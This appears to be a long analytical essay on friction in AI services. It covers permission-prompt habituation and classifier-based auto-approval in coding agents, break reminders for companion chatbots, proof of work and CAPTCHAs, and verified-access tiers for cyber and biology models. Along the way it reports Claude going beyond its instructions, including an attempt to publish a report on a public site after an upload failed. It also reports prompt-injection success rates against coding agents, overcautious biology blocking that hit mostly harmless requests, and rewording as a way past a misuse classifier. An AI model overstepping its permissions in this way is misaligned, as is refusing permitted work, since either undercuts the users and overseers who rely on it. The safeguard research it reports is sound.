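A coding agent can create the same conditions by showing frequent, similar-looking prompts that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many users were approving by reflex.

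A good way to test whether people still read repeated permission prompts is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Approval rates are weaker evidence, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it.

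Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Differences between testers may explain some of this fall, since people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. Repetition within a session also seems not to have been the main problem, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving quickly from their ordinary work, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own files.

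Users rejected a much higher share of Claude's plans, 39% of those it presented for approval. A plan covers a whole task, so people probably see fewer of them and find it easier to have an opinion. But many of the users who rejected a plan may have just wanted something different, rather than spotted a danger.

Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Asking about everything may have protected these users less than asking about a few important things.

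### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in March, and the company began making it the default for individual and team plans in August. Under auto mode, Claude can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files within the project without asking, because version control keeps a record of earlier versions and lets the user review the changes afterwards. Most other actions go to a classifier, which checks whether they are dangerous and whether the user authorised them.

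The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. In an earlier and smaller test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, it blocked 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

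With these error rates, a filter could make prompts more worth reading. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier would flag 83 of them, along with about 400 safe ones. If only flagged actions triggered a prompt, about one in six prompts would be for a dangerous action, instead of one in 1,000. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that auto mode would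 probably do better than a typical user even if the experiment somewhat overstated its advantage.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test both products, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.8% when Auto-review was on. With the newest Claude models, fewer than 0.1% succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so that result provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

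### Can designers keep people's attention?

The simplest response to habituation is to show the prompt less often. In the app-store study, students had roughly twice the odds of rejecting a risky app after a break of at least a day. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which the share of people who immediately noticed a change in a message fell by two thirds when the message was shown more often.

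Software can ask less often by remembering a decision, as Firefox did with SSL warnings. Each Firefox exception applied only to one site with one certificate. An agent could similarly remember approval for an exact command. Users of Claude Code often approved a whole programming language instead, which removed the prompts for dangerous commands as well as safe ones. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules but keeps narrower ones.

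Designers can also vary a prompt's appearance. In the app-store study, some students saw warnings that changed in colour, animation and other ways. By the end, they rejected 76% of risky apps, while students who saw a fixed design rejected 55%. Both groups had started at 87%, so the advantage probably came from variety and not from a more striking design. The varied warnings still lost some of their effect within three weeks.

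This evidence supports varying how a prompt looks, but not varying its wording. The list of permissions changed from app to app in both groups, and students who saw the fixed design still paid less and less attention to it. A confirmation that rephrases the same question each time might hold attention no better. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) reports the research team's caution that the changes should attract attention without annoying people. Giving the most serious prompts a distinct look may be safer, since habituation in the Batman experiment did not spread to warnings that looked very different from routine messages.

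A third option is to interrupt people only before actions they cannot undo. This makes sense when a mistake in a file takes seconds to reverse, though the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's figures show that a classifier can outperform inattentive reviewers, but not whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Testing that would require planting dangerous commands among those prompts too.

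It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The user could have deleted the page later, but anyone who had already read it would still have known what it said. Some people decide whether to review actions manually based on who would suffer from a mistake. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams.

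None of these remedies makes a confirmation prompt a good way to screen users. Habituation is strongest among people who see a prompt most often, and many of them are professionals doing legitimate work. An attacker who opens an account for a single job sees the prompt for the first time and may read it more carefully than those professionals do.

### Reminders to take a break

Some recurring prompts involve no decision by the user. Lawmakers have begun to require such prompts for companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner over many conversations. Twelve American states have passed laws on these products, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027.

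The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a reminder to take a break, but only for users the company knows are minors. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) covers users of all ages but does not mention breaks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares California's law with the newer ones in Oregon and Washington.

| State | Who gets the recurring reminder | Longest gap allowed | Message |
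|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | Three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | Everyone | Three hours, plus a notice at the start, which need not appear more than once a day | The user is not talking to a human |
| Oregon (2027) | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Three hours | Take a break; the output is artificial |
| Washington (2027) | Known minors, and users of systems directed to children | One hour | The user is talking to an AI |

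In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts this. If he is right, the reminder works mainly by interrupting users, since most of them already know what they are talking to, and habituation is therefore a serious concern. A New Yorker who opens a companion app every day could see the same notice 365 times a year, and the law does not require any response to it.

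The recurring reminders have the opposite problem, since many users may never see one. A teenager in California who chats for two hours every evening could stop before the three-hour reminder was due. Washington's hourly rule would reach that teenager but also give heavy users three times as many reminders to get used to.

The studies of security warnings offer only limited guidance here because they measured whether people noticed and avoided a specific danger, whereas a break reminder is supposed to make someone leave a conversation they are enjoying. A limit on use depends less on attention than a reminder does. In September 2026, California's governor signed a set of child-protection bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

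The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 will not show whether break reminders work, because by law they must cover crisis referrals and the company's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and nothing else. Reminders must appear at least every three hours, so companies could test shorter gaps themselves. They could randomly assign teenagers to hourly or three-hourly reminders, compare how long each group stays in a conversation, and check after a few months whether any difference has faded.

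## Can harmful users pay the cost more cheaply than everyone else?

A person who sees the same prompt hundreds of times may stop reading it but still has to click, while someone who misuses a service on a large scale may avoid even the click. The separating condition was derived for users who spend their own time getting past friction, and organised misusers can often reduce that burden. They can automate the task, hire lower-paid people to do it, or invest time or money once and spread it over many uses.

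A friction that takes one minute costs a student 50 cents at the rate used earlier. A hired worker on $3 an hour does it for 5 cents. A program that costs $1,000 to write and almost nothing to run does it for about 0.1 cents per use over a million uses, which is 1/500 of the student's cost. A longer wait widens the gap between the student and the program because it adds almost nothing to the program's cost.

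Honest companies that send many requests can reduce the burden of each request in the same ways. This kind of friction therefore favours large operations over small ones, whatever their intentions, and occasional users face the full burden.

### Charging for e-mail in computing time

The idea of requiring computation for access goes back to efforts to stop junk e-mail. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to do a small calculation for each message, a method now known as proof of work. A fee might also have deterred junk mail, but they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp.

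The calculation had to be moderately hard to do but easy to check. It might take the sender's computer ten seconds to do and the recipient's a hundredth of a second to check. In the simplest version, the sender starts from a number *x* that depends on the message, the recipient and the time, and has to find a number *y* whose square leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by a large prime. Checking *y* takes one multiplication, but finding it takes about a thousand or more if the prime has 1,024 binary digits.

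Dwork and Naor also required that solving 1,000 puzzles take about 1,000 times as much computation as solving one. Otherwise a bulk mailer could prepare once and then solve each puzzle quickly, while a person sending one letter would have to do the full work for it. The rule doesn't stop senders from using cheaper computers or somebody else's. For bulk mail that people want, such as a conference's call for papers, a trusted agent with a secret shortcut would do the calculations for a fee. People could also accept mail from friends without requiring any calculation.

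In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the calculation would have to be to deter spammers. They started with how much a spammer needs to earn from each computer.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computer: $500 over 1,000 days | 50 cents a day |
| Electricity | 25 cents a day |
| Internet connection | At most 25 cents a day |
| Spammer's pay: $100 a day from 100 computers | 100 cents a day |
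| Total to earn | 200 cents a day |
| Price charged per e-mail | 0.1 cent |
| E-mails needed to break even | 2,000 a day |
| Seconds in a day ÷ 2,000 | 43.2 seconds per e-mail |

The result depends heavily on the price of 0.1 cent per e-mail. In 2004 the going rate was about 0.005 cents, and at that rate a two-second calculation would have been roughly enough. But Laurie and Clayton thought proof of work could push the price back up to its historical high of 0.1 cent. About 0.003% of spam e-mails led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cent per e-mail needed a profit of about $33 on each sale. Some advertisers could afford this, since a mortgage lead was worth $50.

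Spammers would buy fast computers, while other people would use whatever they already owned. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the difference, the fastest computers were about four times as fast as the slowest. If the fastest computers were limited to 2,000 e-mails a day, an honest sender with a slow computer could therefore send only 500. That is about eight times the average of about 60 legitimate e-mails a day per computer, not counting mailing lists.

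Spammers could also hijack other people's computers to do the calculations. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked computers and aimed to limit spam to one e-mail per 100 legitimate ones. With 25 billion legitimate e-mails a day, that allows 250 million spam e-mails, or 250 per hijacked computer. To enforce that limit, each calculation would have to take 346 seconds, so an average computer would spend nearly six hours a day on its 60 e-mails.

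To see whom such limits would stop, they examined a day's e-mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The average was 60 e-mails; 0.62% of customers sent more than eight times that number, and 1.56% sent more than four times, which is roughly the daily limit if spammers use hijacked computers. An hourly limit would affect more people, because spammers can run computers day and night, while many people switched theirs on only shortly before sending e-mail. A limit of 11 e-mails an hour would inconvenience 13% of customers.

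In a later mailing-list discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton said the mistake was to think that proof of work could be used to tell good senders from spammers. He rejected the view that hijacking was a loophole in an otherwise sound scheme. Proof of work shows only that somebody's computer did the calculation, and a spammer may control more computers than a small business does.

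### The price of a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as a line of distorted letters, so it requires human effort instead of computing time. By 2010, misusers could buy this effort. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight services that sold solutions. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 solutions, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Some workers earned $10 per 1,000 in 2007, but by 2010 pay had fallen as low as $0.50 as employers turned to countries with cheaper labour.

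If an ordinary user's time is worth $0.50 a minute, the ten seconds they spend on a CAPTCHA are worth about 8 cents. A misuser could buy a solution for a tenth of a cent, about one eightieth as much.

At the time, hiring people was usually cheaper than writing software. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to develop and solves 30% of the puzzles it attempts. To be as cheap as workers who charge $0.50 per 1,000 correct answers, it would have to produce 20 million, and a website could change its puzzles before then. The owner of one solving service told them he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

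Software later caught up with people at solving CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their performance with that of the fastest automated attacks in earlier research.

| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
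| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, click a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choose images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, choose images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is rough, because the software results come from separate studies and the human accuracy figure for distorted text measures how often people agreed with each other. But if software passes a test more often than people do, the test favors the software it is meant to block. People also lose patience. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end, even though they were being paid.

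*Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimates how much time people have spent on reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. It assumes 100 million puzzles a day over 14 years, at 9.8 seconds each for the original text version and 3.53 seconds for its successor. That comes to 512 billion puzzles and 819 million hours, worth about $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. A buyer paying $1 per 1,000 puzzles could have had them all solved for about $0.5 billion. Not all of the users' time was wasted, since their answers also helped to transcribe text and label images.

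### A test for software

In 2026, many website owners want to let some software in, because people send AI agents to shop or search on their behalf. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes a test for such sites that, unlike a CAPTCHA, is meant to admit language models while keeping out simple scripts. The visitor has to read a report of about 600 to 1,100 words and answer a question about it. Eight language models answered correctly 96.5% of the time, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts answered correctly 21% and 4% of the time.

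If a person's time is worth $0.50 a minute, reading a report of average length would take about three and a half minutes, or $1.75 worth of time. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments companies use to price model output. At $1 per million tokens, the test would cost a model's user less than a fifth of a cent. The study didn't test current CAPTCHAs, but it suggests that a company can no longer use a reading task to prove that a person has spent time.

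An attacker can use a language model too, so the test adds only a small cost to abuse that previously needed just a script. Whether that cost is enough to deter abuse depends on how much each abusive request earns.

### When effort stops carrying information

AI can also make a writing requirement useless for screening users. Suppose a company asks users to describe their project before it gives them a vulnerability report. A real defender needs five minutes to describe her work, while an impostor needs 50 minutes to invent something equally convincing. If their time is worth $0.50 a minute, the description costs her $2.50 and him $25. If the report is worth $15 to each of them, only the defender will apply. Once a chatbot can produce either description in 30 seconds, the cost falls to 25 cents each and both will apply.

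Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a similar change in hiring. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it.

Before language models were common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken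 less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The best workers lost work partly because they tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was on who got the work.

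These percentages come from a simulation, and the change in the real market may have been smaller. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, but they found no change in overall hiring or wages. Employers could still have hired the same number of people but chosen different ones. Employers also paid more attention to reputation, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

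The tool also affected applicants who didn't use it. Tailoring became less closely related to callbacks even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. An honest user who spends ten minutes explaining her purpose to an AI company could have the same problem.

In an interview with empiricrafting, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make skill easier to see under some conditions and harder under others. For example, if skilled people gain more from AI than others do, their work may stand out more. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that recruiters who learn that applicants are using language models place more value on good letters written by people, but this helps only if the recruiters can identify those letters. For an AI company, the difficulty is that an experienced fraudster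 may be better than an honest beginner at getting a convincing explanation from a chatbot.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, argues more broadly that some institutions rely on friction unintentionally. A shop can be generous with refunds because asking for one is annoying enough that most people who ask have a good reason. Courts can cope with their caseload because suing is slow and expensive. He calls such friction "load bearing", and expects these systems to break or need new obstacles when AI does the tedious part. He says this has already happened to applications for software jobs through public websites. The Freelancer.com results support him on the loss of information, though that market kept working by relying more on reputation.

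### Moving to another model

Mowshowitz also advises designers to compare an activity's friction with that of its alternatives. For an AI company, the important alternative is often a competitor's model. As Zeckhauser's clinic showed, people put up with an ordeal only for what a service offers beyond their next-best option. If the competitor's answer is nearly as good, a little friction will make both benign and harmful users leave.

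Suppose a criminal values a closed model's help with an intrusion at $500 and an open-weight model's help at $450, and setting up the open-weight model takes $30 worth of his time. He will switch if friction on the closed model costs him more than $80. If he plans ten intrusions, the setup costs only $3 for each, and he will switch if friction costs more than $53 per intrusion. The student who values an answer at $2 might get one worth $1.50 from a free competitor, using 10 cents' worth of her time. She will leave once friction costs her more than 60 cents, which is 72 seconds of her time, instead of the four minutes she would tolerate without the competitor.

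A company that counts a criminal's departure as a success will overstate how much harm it prevented. Suppose friction drives away 100 attempts at misuse, 80 of them move to another model, and they succeed there 90% as often as they would have before. The friction has prevented the equivalent of 28 attempts rather than 100. The company also can't see the 80 attempts that moved, so it can't use them as evidence or close the accounts behind them.

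Open-weight models make displacement especially hard to prevent, because a company cannot impose a wait on copies of its model running on other people's computers. In late 2026, the best of these models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. That is close enough for many tasks, as ./techtipsy found when he finished his security work with GLM 5.3. The gap can be even smaller on easy tasks. In the *Proof-of-Agentness* test, small models from DeepSeek and Qwen, both known for releasing open weights, answered all 100 questions correctly, while Claude Haiku 5.5 got 96 right.

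Friction on a closed model can therefore do the most good when the model offers dangerous help that no open-weight model can match. That lead may last only months, but the delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited. Friction is much less useful against phishing e-mails, which older models can already write.

### Making misuse unprofitable

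Friction can be useful even if every harmful user can get past it. *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, which addresses Laurie and Clayton's objection, describes the aim of proof of work as making it unprofitable to send a large number of messages while letting legitimate users send a few. Motoyama and colleagues defend CAPTCHAs on similar grounds, arguing that a CAPTCHA succeeds if attackers can solve it but no longer profit from doing so.

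Spammers have to earn back the cost of opening each account. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that this takes about 100 messages, based on a CAPTCHA price of 0.1 cent and estimated earnings of 0.001 cents per message. If an e-mail provider closes spam accounts before they send that many, spammers will lose money, even though all of them can get past the CAPTCHA.

The estimate of earnings comes from a single study of spam sent in a different way, and Motoyama and colleagues note that sending spam from webmail accounts could cost over 100 times as much. If webmail spam also earned 100 times as much, an account would earn back its cost with its first message. The CAPTCHA would then protect the provider only if the provider could stop spam before any was sent.

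This approach works best against misuse that earns very little per attempt, such as spam, and does not deter the $500 intrusion. It also works only if misusers face the friction repeatedly, either because it applies to every use or because the company keeps closing their accounts, and if they use the service far more than benign users do. E-mail did not meet this last requirement. Laurie and Clayton found that any limit low enough to stop spammers would also stop some honest senders.

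Exemptions for trusted heavy users can widen the gap, because misusers would have a reason to obtain them too. Dwork and Naor planned for some exemptions. Laurie and Clayton agreed that a scheme would need them, but expected them to make it complicated and fragile. The linguist who wants an AI to label 100,000 sentences would need one, as would many businesses.

AI may also increase what each attempt earns. At 0.1 cent per e-mail and a response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser needed a profit of $33 on each sale to break even. If better-written messages raised the response rate tenfold, a profit of $3.30 would be enough. The cost per message would have to rise tenfold to deter the same advertisers, and honest senders would pay it too.

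A company can add a second obstacle only for accounts that look suspicious, which spares other users the extra effort. Google did this by following its CAPTCHA with a text-message check when, for instance, several sign-ups came from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues report that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the black market, then became hard to buy at any price. The evidence is anecdotal, and they expected criminals to respond by hijacking phones. But phone numbers were harder to get in bulk than solved CAPTCHAs, and AI companies have turned to identity checks for the same reason.

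## How does checking identity differ from demanding effort?

Anyone willing to put in the effort can get past an ordeal, but a company that uses verified access can still turn them away. OpenAI, for example, warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to its cybersecurity programme. An identity check also gives the company evidence about applicants and lets it identify them if it needs to act against them later.

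Checking identity could deter a criminal even when any wait long enough to stop him would stop a student first. Suppose both have shown a passport, and that punishment for misuse, through fines, lost work or prison, is as bad as losing $50,000. The criminal values help with an intrusion at $500, so he is better off staying away if the chance of punishment is above 1%. The student faces the same loss only if somebody wrongly accuses her. She values an answer at $2, so she will accept a risk of punishment of up to 1 in 25,000 per answer.

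More generally, let *q* be the chance that a harmful request leads to punishment, *e* the chance that a benign one does, and *v* the value of the answer to each user. Some size of penalty will deter the harmful user and not the benign one if

*q*/*e* > *v* for harmful users ÷ *v* for benign users.

For the criminal and the student, the right-hand side is 250. A wait can hardly reach that ratio, but an investigation might well be 250 times as likely to lead to punishment for an intrusion as for an honest question, because investigators can look at what each person did.

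The deterrent fails if the penalty doesn't reach the right person. A criminal who verifies with someone else's passport, or who lives where nobody will prosecute him, risks only losing the account. An identity check also establishes only who the user is. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access will require more confidence in that, as well as in which systems the user is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

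### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. It argued that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "created friction for good-faith work", because the same request can serve defence or attack. The programme offered to replace many small obstacles with a single larger one. That may be worthwhile for a professional who runs into refusals every day, but probably not for someone with a single question.

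Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only scheme. Everyone else used a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, with classifiers monitoring for suspicious activity. Verified users still had to follow OpenAI's rules, which banned stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

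The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the identity check involves a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, there are also "know your customer" checks, like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced on 14 April that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can look for flaws in compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered this model first to vetted security companies, organisations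 and researchers.

OpenAI also warned that users of its more permissive models might not be able to have "zero data retention", which means that the company does not store their requests. This fits the aim of accountability, since verifying a user's name is of little use if the company cannot see what that user does.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's expansion of access as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic was more cautious at the time, giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, its strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

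### What each user gets

In May, OpenAI published examples of how its models respond at different levels of access. In one, a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user with default access to GPT-5.5 might see a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with advice to rephrase the request or join the programme. Or the model might decline to write the exploit and offer safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions.

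The advice to rephrase may weaken the check. It helps a defender who has been misunderstood, but an attacker can also use it to keep rewording his request until the classifier misses it, without having to give his name.

Even for a verified user, GPT-5.5 declined to test the exploit on a live website, and offered instead to check whether systems the user owned were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was giving to some defenders of critical infrastructure, built the attack and tried it successfully on a local test server. OpenAI said this model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. Users who passed the extra vetting therefore got fewer refusals for work in which it matters a great deal who owns the target.

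### Hardware keys and Daybreak

A thief who takes over a verified account gets its permissions and leaves someone else to take the blame. To prevent this, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. This setting protects an account against fake login pages. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems offered similar protection.

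OpenAI then required individuals to have a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy. Biometric Update reported that the rule would start on 1 September, but OpenAI's current help page gives existing members until 1 October. OpenAI may have extended the deadline, and its own page is the more reliable source.

A physical security key protects better against theft than against collusion, because a verified person who wants to sell access can mail the key to the buyer. But the seller would be risking their own reputation, so these accounts would probably cost more to buy than accounts anyone can open.

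These rules also make verification partly an ordeal, because some eligible people will not or cannot complete it. An individual needs a paid plan, two secure ways to log in and a qualifying key before the identity check can begin, so an applicant may buy a key and then be refused. Some people, like the engineer ./techtipsy, do not apply. Others may lack the right documents or equipment, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region.

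By late November, the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. OpenAI now has two verified tiers, Blue and Red.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks to test security |
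| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Needs separate approval |

An individual who passes every check gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The permissive setting is off by default, and the small extra step of switching it on when needed limits the damage if a verified user gives an agent a careless instruction.

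OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion is hard to reconcile with the company's wish not to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. A freelancer who looks after one small shop's website may be honest but contribute little to the ecosystem.

### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also relaxes safeguards by tier, but gives more detail about what counts as proof of someone's work. Its middle tier allows penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

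| Tier | Work | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or business details; a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Professional certifications, accreditations or test reports | Two weeks |
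| Specialized Access | Attacks to test systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test such systems; a review in collaboration with the US government | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access resembles the kind of restriction Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, which burdens impostors much more than intended recipients. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent client reference or report. An established firm already has these things and only needs to submit them, while an impostor would have to register a firm a year in advance and employ two certified testers. The one-year requirement also excludes an honest, unaccredited firm that opened six months ago.

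Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible now that a chatbot can write a convincing description of almost any job. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Someone could lie about this, but the false statement would be tied to their verified name.

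Anthropic might turn down even an honest, correctly identified organisation. An October version of the page lists reasons that include the legal environment the organisation works in, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. These reasons concern where the capabilities might end up rather than suspicion of the applicant.

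Since April, the two companies' policies have become more alike, and on access for individuals they have switched positions. All of Anthropic's tiers now include its Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a photo ID can apply to use its strongest cybersecurity model for defensive work. OpenAI, which began with the more open approach, keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for individuals.

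### Biology

OpenAI grants trusted access for biology research to organisations, not individuals. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Approved organisations can use OpenAI's main models for work such as vaccine development, genetic data analysis and public health.

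Much of the scheme applies after approval. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Unless the law forbids it, the organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over prohibited use. OpenAI can suspend access or go to court.

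These terms give the organisation a reason to watch its own scientists. This may work better than checking passports, because a laboratory manager knows who is meant to be working on which virus. But scientists without an institution then have nobody to vouch for them.

OpenAI has a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats.

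Anthropic started with blunter restrictions on its general model, Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detected a biology question, it passed the request to an older, less capable model, Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. Users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

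In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. This suggests that most of the requests it had been blocking did not need blocking, even by Anthropic's later standard. The change helped ordinary users, such as people trying to understand a laboratory result, without requiring them to prove their identity. It did not help professionals in virology, toxicology or molecular design, because Anthropic still could not tell their work from preparations for an attack. Anthropic offers them a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to more permissive safeguards.

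Better classifiers and identity checks are partial substitutes. A classifier can clear plainly harmless requests, which leaves the identity check for requests that would look the same whether or not the user is legitimate. If the classifier is crude, a company has to demand identification from many people who shouldn't need it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude classifier because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It has since made the opposite choice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out the measures the company was taking to slow down. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, because it had found that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026,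 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

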